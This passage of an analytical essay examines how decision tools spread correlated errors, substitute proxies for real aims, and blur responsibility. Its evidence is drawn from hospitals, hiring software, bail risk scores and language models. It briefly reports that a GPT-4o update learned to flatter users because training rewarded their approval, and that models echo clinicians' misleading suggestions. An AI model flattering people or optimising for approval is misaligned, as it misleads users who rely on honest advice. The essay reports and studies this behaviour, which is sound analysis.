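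Once people trace an error to a tool's design, they can often correct it faster than they could change a habit. One hospital found that most of its duplicate drug orders came from standard order sets and from different doctors treating the same patient. It revised the sets, retrained staff and changed the alerts, and duplicates fell by 85 percent in 84 weeks. Training lawyers has been less effective. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that fake citations persist despite court orders, ethics opinions and courses.

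But somebody has to trace the error first. In the review of ordering errors from six sites, the reports were so uneven that analysts could assign a cause to only 31 percent of those involving the computer (*Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports*). The owner must also be willing to act. Carcillo doubted that administrators would give up an expensive system unless an agency made them. Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles did withdraw its new ordering system in January 2003, after almost all of its doctors protested.

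Language models are harder to correct than ordering systems. In an ordering system, a programmer can find and rewrite the instruction that leaves an old dose active. An invented legal case can't be traced to a line of code in a language model, so developers can make such inventions rarer but can't remove their cause. Courts have therefore made the people who file documents responsible for checking citations. UNC Law Library reports that one US state has changed its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited".

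## The same error repeated for every user

A doctor who misreads a scan harms one patient, and a colleague who rereads it may catch the mistake. If both doctors rely on the same software, the second may repeat the mistake. Mistakes that several judges or systems tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors. The displacement ratio does not detect them, because it counts errors the same way whether they affect many people once or a few people repeatedly.

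### Why more judges may not help

Suppose a benefits office sets a family's payment ten times, with a different official each time. The officials are right on average, but their individual estimates miss with a variance (the average squared miss) of σ². Let r be the correlation between any two officials' errors. It is 0 if one official's error gives no clue to another's and 1 if they all make the same error. The variance of the average of n estimates is

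σ²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Adding judges shrinks only the second term. For ten judges, with a typical individual miss σ of $100, the formula gives:

| Correlation r | Variance of the average | Typical miss of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10σ² | $32 |
| 0.5 | 0.55σ² | $74 |
| 1 | σ² | $100 |

At a correlation of 0.5, ten officials are worth fewer than two independent ones, and hiring a hundred more would barely help.

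A single tool that every official follows removes the noise between them but raises r to 1. If the tool is typically off by $50, half as much as an official, a typical payment becomes more accurate. But if the tool makes the same mistake about this family every time, the ten payments will typically be off by $500 in total, compared with about $316 when independent officials' errors partly cancel.

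The effect is clearer when people can get a second opinion. Suppose assessors wrongly refuse 2 percent of eligible people, and a person needs only one approval. Three assessors who err independently will all refuse 8 in every million eligible people (0.02³), while three who follow the same tool will all refuse 20,000 in every million. An audit of any one assessor would find the same 2 percent error rate in both cases.

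But a person who needs all three approvals is better off with the shared tool, because one wrong rejection is enough to ruin their case. Independent assessors would make at least one mistake for 5.9 percent of eligible people, and the shared tool for only 2 percent. Correlated errors do harm when one approval is enough. Real assessors are never fully independent, since some cases mislead nearly everyone, so the chance that all three are wrong is higher than 8 in a million.

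### A more accurate tool that makes everyone worse off

In these examples, sharing a tool changes who suffers the errors. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that sharing a tool can also lower the average quality of decisions, even if the tool is more accurate than each judge it replaces. Algorithmic monoculture means many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's whole crop if every field grows the same plant.

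In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value, the same for both firms, which neither firm can see. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The two evaluators are equally accurate and make independent errors. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available, and candidates accept any offer.

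Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0. A firm's own evaluator puts the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard model in which rankings closer to the truth are more likely, the average value of the person a firm hires is:

| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
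| Firm uses its own evaluator | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both use it and get 6.18, although they would have got 6.21 if neither had used it. When they share a list, the firm that hires second must take the next name on it, whereas an independent evaluator might have noticed that the list was wrong. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey longer.

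The theorem requires two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either ranking must be better, on average, than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival has used a less accurate ranking. These conditions often hold, but not always. In one standard ranking model, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in another example, with 15 candidates, it helps.

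The loss can also be small. It was about 4 percent in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, and average quality fell only from 0.552 to 0.551 in another example with three firms. The loss disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) set an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture there did not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. The theorem shows that a tool's accuracy for one user is not enough to decide whether everyone should use it, but it gives little reason to expect large losses.

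### How often language models make the same mistake

Using language models from different companies may not prevent monoculture, because different models often give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this in two large sets of multiple-choice results. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

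Models' errors matched more often when the same company had made them. The errors of more accurate models also matched more often, even when different companies had made the models. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. Even so, a second opinion offers little protection against these errors, because both advisers are likely to make them.

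Later results show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. On 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model was right, but the vote could not identify which one. The vote included weaker models, so a vote among only the strongest might have been more accurate.

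Kim's measure leaves out how often two models fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) includes this by measuring shared wrong answers as a proportion of all pairings in which at least one model is wrong. This figure is more useful for someone choosing a second adviser, because two models that rarely fail on the same question can still check each other.

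### Applicants whom every employer rejects

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) raised the concern that shared algorithms could shut the same individuals out everywhere. The best evidence from real decisions comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records of about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers. All the employers screened applicants with software from one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks, and a model for each job either recommended them or did not. Most of the games were the same for every job, and the company reused an applicant's results for 330 days.

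Ten percent of people who applied for four jobs were recommended for none of them, as were 4 percent of those who applied for ten. The models turned down 41.8 percent of applications on average, so if each decision had been independent, roughly 3 percent of people would have been turned down all four times and 0.02 percent all ten. In their own comparison, which allowed for differences between jobs, the researchers also found more people rejected everywhere than chance would produce. The figure for ten applications is uncertain, though, because only 522 people made exactly that many.

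To see whether ordinary hiring has the same pattern, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. The number of applicants rejected everywhere matched what independent decisions would produce. But the experimenters had made the invented applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so human recruiters who agreed about ability would also reject some of them repeatedly. The pymetrics data do not measure how well applicants would have done the job, so they show that rejections cluster, but not how many were mistakes.

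The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But in a simulation where people applied for a plausible range of jobs, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected for every job below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

Language models could produce similar results. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate résumés, then simulated 20 firms that each picked one of the models at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had picked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent would have got none, though part of the difference may be because some résumés suited no firm.

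Hedden and Raghavan (2026) offer a strong reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. If 90 firms have one vacancy each and 100 people apply, ten people will go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90, though sharing an algorithm changes which ten. Kim's team also found that, in their simulated job market, successful applicants ended up with employers they liked better when all the firms used one model, because the top candidates received several offers and could choose.

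This reply assumes a fixed number of places, which many decisions do not have. If shared software misses a woman's cancer, no other patient's cancer is found as a result. If such software wrongly refuses a benefit to everyone with an unusual work history, nobody else necessarily receives the money. The concern about people failing everywhere is therefore better founded in medicine and welfare than in hiring, where researchers have measured such failures most directly. Hedden, a philosopher, and Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 model, leave medicine and criminal justice to later work.

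### When the user's guess shapes the second opinion

Errors can also pass from the person to the tool. A doctor who tells a chatbot what she suspects before asking its opinion may have her own suspicion repeated to her. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 61 published hospital cases and 21 versions of eight language models. Each model first worked on the case alone, then saw it again with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and instructions to do its own analysis.

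The models shared at least three diagnoses with the expert clinician in 65.8 percent of runs when they worked alone, and in 93.5 percent after seeing the expert's list. For recommended next steps, the figure rose from 20.3 to 53.8 percent. Some agreement is natural when the models and the expert are both competent, so the increases measure the list's influence on the models better than the final percentages do.

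An expert's list of diagnoses made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely, on average, to include the correct one, but some of that gain was copying because the correct diagnosis was on the list. A misleading list that omitted the correct diagnosis made them 5.4 points less likely to include it. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and zero for one version of Gemini 3 Pro. Lopez and colleagues conclude that the models amplify a clinician's reasoning, good or bad, and are not a reliable independent safety net.

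Losing independence matters even when the model rarely gets worse. If a doctor and a model are each wrong in 10 percent of cases, independently of each other, both will be wrong in 1 percent. If the model instead repeats the doctor's diagnosis half the time, its own error rate stays at 10 percent, but both will be wrong in 5.5 percent of cases. The doctor is also likely to treat the repetition as confirmation.

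The simplest remedy is for the doctor to ask for the model's opinion before giving her own. This conflicts with the advice to write down an answer before seeing the tool's, unless she doesn't show the model what she wrote. In tests on three models, telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered most or all of the accuracy lost to misleading lists and kept the benefit of expert ones.

Lopez's team also ran each model 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Without this filter, the models repeated 32.1 percent of the misleading clinician's potentially fatal suggestions at least once. With it, they repeated 5.3 percent and kept about 73 percent of the helpful steps. GPT-4o still repeated 29.6 percent of the potentially fatal suggestions after filtering. As in the formula for averages, combining runs removes errors that vary from run to run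 but not those a model makes consistently.

A model that ignores its user would also make errors, because it would reject valid corrections. In tests using scripted clinician arguments, GPT-4o always changed a wrong diagnosis when the argument was for the correct one, but it also changed a correct diagnosis 97 percent of the time when the argument was for a plausible wrong one. Versions of GPT-5 with extended reasoning changed a correct diagnosis in only 6 to 7 percent of cases, but accepted a valid correction in only about 27 percent. The tests did not use real conversations with doctors, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

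### When one correction repairs the error for everyone

Defenders of shared tools reply that a shared error is easier to find, and that the tool's owner can correct it once for every user. Hedden and Raghavan argue, for example, that discrimination is easier to trace to one algorithm's ranking than to the combined effect of many.

Suppose a tool's maker investigates a fault after 20 reports, and users report one case in ten. About 200 people will suffer the error before the investigation starts, whether 50 clinics use the tool or 5,000. If 50 clinics each used a different tool with its own fault, about 10,000 people would suffer errors before the investigations started. Sharing one tool therefore means fewer people are harmed before investigation, although a widely used tool harms more people on each day of the repair.

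The advantage depends on users learning that an answer was wrong and reporting it to someone who can compare cases. A wrong default dose in a prescribing system often meets these conditions, because a pharmacist can recognise it and a programmer can change it. But a job applicant wrongly rejected by software seldom learns of the mistake, and no single employer can see that others have rejected her too.

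Even with all the data in one place, people can miss signs of discrimination if they look only at the overall totals. US regulators look for possible discrimination when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of White applicants, which passes that test. When Bommasani's team examined each job separately, 10.6 percent of the jobs they could test failed it for Black applicants. They could find this only because the company had agreed to share its records.

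The owner must also be willing to correct the error. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government kept using the same faulty method for years to calculate welfare debts. Even a willing owner may not fully succeed, because an update that fixes one error in a language model may introduce a new one for every user.

Some shared errors also prevent anyone from collecting evidence that would expose them. If every lender refuses a certain kind of borrower, no lender learns that such people would have repaid. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. In their simulations, groups that learned separately were more likely to discover the best option than one group that shared all its information and always chose whatever looked best so far. Pooling the separate groups' initial information removed most of the single group's disadvantage in their hiring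 model, but they doubt firms could always do this in practice.

A lender could instead approve a few rejected applicants at random and see whether they repay. That lender would bear the losses on bad loans, while every other lender using the tool would benefit from the results. The tool's maker or a regulator may therefore have to organise such tests and share the cost.

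## When the tool answers a different question from the one that matters

A lender that approves a few rejected applicants at random can find out whether they repay, but not whether repayment was the right thing to predict. If a public bank exists to help poor farmers, its safest borrowers may be those who would have managed without a loan.

Software needs a target that someone can measure. The target is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing people care about. Burns and Studer had a similar substitution in mind when they called Weinberg's solutions reductionistic. When a tool predicts a proxy, its error has two parts:

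aim − prediction = (aim − target) + (target − prediction)

Better data and better models shrink only the second part. Most error counts also measure only that part, so a displacement ratio based on them can look excellent even when the gap between the target and the aim has not narrowed.

### Cost in place of need

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to help choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). They had the records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The software calculated a risk score from each patient's insurance claims for the previous year. The hospital automatically put forward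 patients above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The software predicted what each patient's care would cost in the coming year, without using the patient's race. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients with the same score. Laboratory results and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

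The cause was the difference between needing care and receiving it. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients' care. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Any model that predicts cost accurately will reproduce this gap, so improving the software's predictions would not have helped.

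To measure the disparity, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A real tool would probably produce a smaller change, because it would have to predict patients' illnesses, while the simulation used the illnesses they turned out to have.

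The manufacturer's choice to predict cost was reasonable, because insurers record costs carefully and hospitals run these programmes partly to save money. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten leading products by how well they predicted cost, so its test could not reveal the problem.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest.

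| What the model predicted | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models performed reasonably well on each of these measures, but changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group.

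The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers and the company replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, and kept the rest of the model the same, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758. This was a trial version, which they hoped to develop for a later release.

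Redefinition can therefore sometimes be undone easily. It was possible here because hospital records already contained a better measure of need. The new target is still a proxy. People who seldom see a doctor have undiagnosed illnesses, so counting diagnosed conditions probably understates need among some of the same patients. Hospitals also assume that the sickest patients will benefit most from the programme, and neither version of the software tests that assumption.

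### Risk scores in court

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home until trial, must post bail first, or stays in jail. The law often requires the judge to consider only the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit a crime. Bail therefore looks like a pure prediction problem, and Meehl found that formulas usually match or beat experts at such problems.

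Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model on cases from New York City. They could see how defendants behaved only if a judge had released them. One way they dealt with this was to use differences in strictness between judges who received similar cases. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and let the model choose which of them to jail, until it had jailed as many people as a stricter judge. They then compared the model's choices with the stricter judge's.

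In one simulation, the model reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. However, "crime" in these figures means failing to appear in court, because New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight.

The simulation assumes that the model's ranking decides who goes to jail, but courts have given the scores to judges, who decide. The economist and law professor Megan Stevenson complained in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* that there was "virtually no evidence" on what happened once judges had the scores. She studied Kentucky, which made risk assessment mandatory in 2011.

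In the following months, the share of defendants released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). By the start of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the reporter. The number of people in jail before trial fell only slightly, and this effect faded too, according to an opinion article in The Hill. Many of the people now released without bail would presumably have paid it before.

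Judges also responded differently from place to place. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Arvind Narayanan (2025) quotes Stevenson's finding that judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. White defendants therefore benefited more statewide, although Black and white defendants in the same county saw similar gains. Examining the scores alone could not have revealed this disparity, because it came from how judges responded to them.

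Some of the tool's influence had little to do with prediction. Kentucky's judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others, and Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this difference to isolate the recommendation's effect. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 50 percent. Albright argues that the recommendation protects judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, the public may blame the judge, whereas nobody can observe that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. A judge who followed a recommendation can point to it, so the tool makes leniency safer for her even if it gives her no new information about the defendant.

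Virginia gave judges risk scores to use in sentencing, though a sentence may legitimately depend on more than risk. In a 2019 version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores shorter ones. But the final version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), found no detectable drop in imprisonment or gain in public safety. Judges had departed from the recommendations systematically, which suggested they had other aims.

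One of these aims was leniency towards the young. Youth raises a risk score because young people reoffend more often, but many judges consider young offenders less culpable. A judge who spares a 19-year-old from prison for this reason may fully accept the prediction that he is likely to reoffend, because she is deciding what he deserves, which the score does not measure.

This defence of overrides is weaker for bail, where the law in many places excludes such aims. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 percent of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10 percent did better, apparently because they used information the algorithm lacked. Most overrides in that setting were probably mistakes by the law's standard, although a judge may disagree with the law.

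Kentucky and Virginia are weaker evidence against Kleinberg's model itself, because both states used simpler tools. Judges' behaviour may therefore not explain the whole shortfall. Results elsewhere have varied. The Hill's article reports that pretrial detention fell dramatically in New Jersey after a reform that included risk assessment, and rose in Lucas County, Ohio. New Jersey almost abolished cash bail at the same time, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the risk scores.

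### The argument against predictive optimization

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Narayanan argue that such disappointments have common causes. Predictive optimization is their name for using machine learning to predict what individuals will do or experience, and basing decisions about them on those predictions. They contend that the same flaws recur in criminal justice, welfare, education and other fields, and that an organisation should have to show it has dealt with them before using such a system.

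One flaw of predictive tools is that what they predict can differ from what their users want to achieve. Another is that predicting who will do badly does not show whom an intervention will help. Narayanan gives the example of software that identifies students likely to leave college. One student is failing her courses, and another plans to leave to run a start-up that already has investors. They may have the same risk score, but tutoring would help only the first.

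Narayanan traces the gap between target and aim to how organisations choose their goals. He draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators cannot rank their values in the abstract, and that they find out how much speed matters to them compared with accuracy, for instance, by choosing between actual policies. But software needs someone to state the goal first. If officials can't do this, the most persistent lobby may choose the goal, or a programmer may pick whichever target is most convenient.

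Allocating organ transplants by algorithm can neglect part of what doctors care about. They may want to save as many years of life as possible, but may also think that some patients have a stronger claim than others. Narayanan argues that algorithms have favoured the first aim, with little public debate about the change. A written formula does give the public something to debate, however. A committee of doctors might have weighed the two aims more sensitively, or it might only have made the decision less open to the public.

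Even with an accurate prediction of the right outcome, a court has to choose how high the risk must be before it jails someone. Kleinberg and colleagues left that choice to judges and society. Narayanan describes a survey in which Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. People feared jail so much that, by Stevenson and Mayson's estimate, only an extremely high risk of serious crime would justify detention, and no existing tool could identify people who posed one. Answers to hypothetical questions are a rough guide to what people value, but if the survey is even roughly right, a court that used a model to jail the same number of people more accurately would still jail far too many.

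Narayanan's chapter describes a similar mistake about fairness. Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical tests of whether an algorithm treats groups equally, but he argues that fairness is a property of the whole decision-making system, including appeals, officials and budgets. Companies that sell hiring software advertise that it has passed audits for bias, but few outsiders have tested whether it can identify good workers. When journalists tested one tool that scored video interviews, adding a bookshelf to the background raised the candidate's score. A tool that scored everyone at random could pass an audit for bias, so passing one is weak evidence that a tool treats applicants well.

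He wants organisations to use more measurement when they compare policies, for example when deciding whether a welfare agency should spend its money on predicting who is neediest or on helping more people. His objection is therefore strongest where a decision serves several aims that people rank differently, as in sentencing and organ allocation. It is weaker for breast screening, where finding cancer is close to what patients want from the software, although some cancers would never cause harm if left undetected.

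### The proxies people use

People use proxies too. A bail judge who wants to avoid a scandal may treat the seriousness of the charge as a measure of danger. Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, are sceptical of automated decisions about people, but they acknowledge that qualitative judgements are hard and that people often rely on numbers instead, as when they choose a law school by its magazine ranking.

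Doctors in Obermeyer's study did little to correct the scores, which used cost as a proxy for health, even though they had medical records and were free to disagree. They decided which of the patients above the 55th percentile to enrol, and 19.2 percent of those enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and the difference could have been chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9 percent.

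A proxy is easier to find and change in an algorithm than in human judgment. The cost target was written into the software, so researchers could replace it and measure the result within the same data, which nobody can do with the impressions of several hundred doctors. Narayanan agrees that bias is easier to measure in a centralised automated system than in scattered human decisions, and suggests that this is one reason algorithms have attracted so much criticism. A tool can therefore look worse than the people it replaced merely because it is easier to check.

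But proxies that could be inspected often aren't, because most such software is proprietary. Obermeyer and colleagues were unusual in having access to the software's inputs and target as well as data on patients' later health. Organisations that want the advantage of inspectable proxies have to let outsiders inspect them.

Solove and Matsumi also object that turning a decision into numbers changes the decision. Facts that are easy to record gain weight, and the rest drop out. A person using a rough rule can abandon it when it plainly doesn't fit, but Facebook made its moderators follow written rules almost as software would. Narayanan tells of one moderator who reviewed a photograph of a Black child with a white family. The caption said that every home needs a pet, and there was no animal in the photograph. She considered the post racist, but her manager would not remove it because no rule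 covered the combination of picture and words.

The freedom to abandon a rule lets a judge spare a young offender, but it also let Kentucky's judges return to their old habits. Whether discretion corrects a bad proxy or brings back a worse one depends on who exercises it, and the bail studies suggest that only a minority of judges do so well.

### Language models and open-ended instructions

A hospital can ask a language model, in ordinary words, to find the patients who would benefit most from extra nursing, without choosing a column of data as the target. The model can use a nurse's note that a patient has no way to reach the clinic, which a model based on insurance claims would miss. Similarly, a court could include both risk and culpability in its instructions. This removes part of the problem Narayanan describes, because officials can state several aims without turning them into a formula.

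To teach a language model what a good answer is, developers train it partly on people's ratings of its answers and partly on tasks with answers that a computer can check. A rating measures how good an answer seems to the person reading it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users. The company later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the training signal, which had weakened other signals that kept flattery in check. The model had become better at winning users' approval, which the training used as a proxy for helpfulness.

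The hospital also needs to test the model's rankings before relying on them. Comparing them with patients' later costs would repeat the original mistake, and comparing them with doctors' past choices would favor a model that copies doctors who had followed a cost-based score. The problem of choosing a target has moved from the model's design to its evaluation, where it may get less attention because it looks like a technical detail.

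The proxy is also harder to find in a prompted model. An engineer could read the cost target in the older software's specification. A prompt to identify the neediest patients shows what the hospital wanted, but the model may still rank patients with long records higher, and they have often received the most care. The model's explanation of its ranking may not reveal this.

Obermeyer's basic test would still work, because it compares patients' scores with their later health without looking inside the model. A hospital could run the test by keeping every ranking and following both the patients it enrolled and those it turned down. No comparable test exists for advice on whether to dismiss an employee.

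## Who is held responsible when an assisted decision goes wrong

A manager who dismisses the wrong employee on a language model's advice may have to defend the decision before a tribunal, and her company may have to pay for it. Being responsible in such a case can mean causing the harm, being to blame for it, having to explain what happened, or having to pay. Blame normally requires that a person knew or should have known what they were doing, and could have done otherwise. These responsibilities could fall on different people long before computers existed. If a delivery driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist, the driver is to blame, but his employer usually pays.

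A decision aid can divide responsibility so that different parties cause the harm, take the blame, explain the error, and pay for it. Suppose a doctor works out a dose herself and gets it wrong. She caused the harm, she is to blame if she was careless, she can explain her reasoning, and her hospital or insurer pays. Now suppose a program suggests the wrong dose because a programmer entered the wrong unit, and the doctor approves it at the end of a long shift. The programmer's mistake started the harm, but the doctor's name is on the order, so colleagues may blame her. The hospital has to explain the error to the family, though it can't inspect the program. Whether the hospital or the software company pays may depend on a contract that neither the doctor nor the patient has read.

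### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) describes four barriers to holding anyone answerable for harm involving computers. She called one of them the problem of many hands. When a large group builds something, no single member may have done enough to seem at fault. Her example was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its software had faults, its engineers had left out the mechanical locks that protected patients on earlier models, and its operators had grown used to cryptic error messages. Kroll and colleagues note that hospitals and regulators also discounted the early incidents.

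Another barrier to accountability is the belief that bugs are inevitable, which makes each bug look like bad luck. People also use the computer as a scapegoat, as when a clerk says that "the computer" refused a claim. Finally, software companies claim ownership of their programs but use licences to disclaim liability for what the programs do. Nissenbaum thought that somebody was usually answerable despite these barriers. She wanted software sellers to pay for the harm their software caused even when they had not been careless, but warned against treating payment as a substitute for an explanation.

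In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that nobody deserves blame for the harm done by a machine that learns. He assumed that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control its behaviour. A machine that learns changes its own rules as it operates, so its maker and operator can no longer fully predict or control it. Blaming them would therefore be unjust, and the machine is not a person who can deserve blame.

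The weakest part of Matthias's argument is its premise about foresight. A hospital can know roughly how many of a model's answers will be wrong, even if it cannot predict which ones. CORA, the dermatology system described earlier, was wrong in about one decision in eight. A hospital that adopts such a tool without checking its error rate is to blame for taking that risk, even though nobody could have foreseen the particular mistake. His argument works better for kinds of error that careful testing gave nobody reason to expect. Many decision aids also don't learn while in use, and a person usually approves their output, so someone at least appears to be in control.

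In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compared the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She worried that the operator, as the nearest human, takes the blame and so protects the technology and its makers.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. When a light on the control panel went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Misled by this and other instruments, they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor's core melted. Early accounts blamed the operators, although they had acted on what the panel showed them.

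Matthias thinks nobody can fairly be blamed, while Elish thinks people do blame somebody, but often the wrong person. Psychological research gives Elish some support. Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, cite evidence that people spread credit for a good outcome widely but blame fewer individuals for a bad one. They add that blame often depends on differences in power, so that people who are already disadvantaged get more of it than they deserve. They also cite an experiment in which people gave a robot described as autonomous almost as much blame as they gave the human working with it. Blaming the robot would reduce the blame on its maker as well as on the human.

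The person in a crumple zone is sometimes partly to blame. In March 2018 an experimental Uber self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if needed, had been looking at her phone. US investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for doing little to stop its drivers from becoming complacent. The company had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and cut the crew from two people to one. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, so the criminal case dealt only with Vasquez's share of the blame. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

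### Is there a gap, and would it matter?

Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, first published in 2020. He argues that responsibility takes several forms and people can respond to a harmful machine in ways that fit at least one of them. They can demand reasons for what it did, treat the failure as a sign of a flaw in it, or impose consequences by correcting it or shutting it down. According to Stedtler and Leventi, the philosopher Fabio Tollon likewise concludes that AI does not erode people's ability to assign responsibility in these ways.

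Part of this dispute is about what "responsibility gap" means. Tigard is right that much can still be done when no one is guilty. For example, a hospital can sensibly withdraw a faulty program. But correcting a program doesn't give an injured patient an apology or compensation, and Matthias could say that this is the gap he meant.

John Danaher accepts that there are responsibility gaps and welcomes some of them. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he considers decisions in which every option wrongs somebody. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it has to let one of them die, and she may feel guilty for years although she did nothing wrong. If a machine made the choice, nobody would have to feel that guilt. Danaher acknowledges that handing over such choices has drawbacks, and he does not recommend it for every hard decision.

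His argument depends on the choice really being tragic. The officials who design a machine have an interest in describing an avoidable harm as a tragic one. Relieving people of blame can also shield bad decisions. Lenient recommendations seemed to protect the Kentucky judges in Albright's bail study, but a recommendation to jail someone harmless would protect a judge just as well.

One practical reply is that a legislature can decide who pays for harm without settling who is to blame. Under strict liability, a maker pays for harm caused by a defective product even if nobody proves it was careless. Suppose a fault in a prescribing program causes an average of $400 of harm a year at each of 5,000 hospitals, or $2 million in all, and would cost $300,000 to repair. If each hospital pays for its own errors, none has a financial reason to fund the repair, whereas a maker that had to pay for all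 the harm would save $1.7 million in the first year by repairing the fault. The same reasoning counts against making the maker pay for every error, because only a hospital can stop its doctors from ignoring correct warnings.

Assigning liability works well for deciding who pays, and it can give the right party a reason to prevent errors. It is less useful for finding out what went wrong, because a company can settle a claim on condition that the details stay secret.

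### Robodebt

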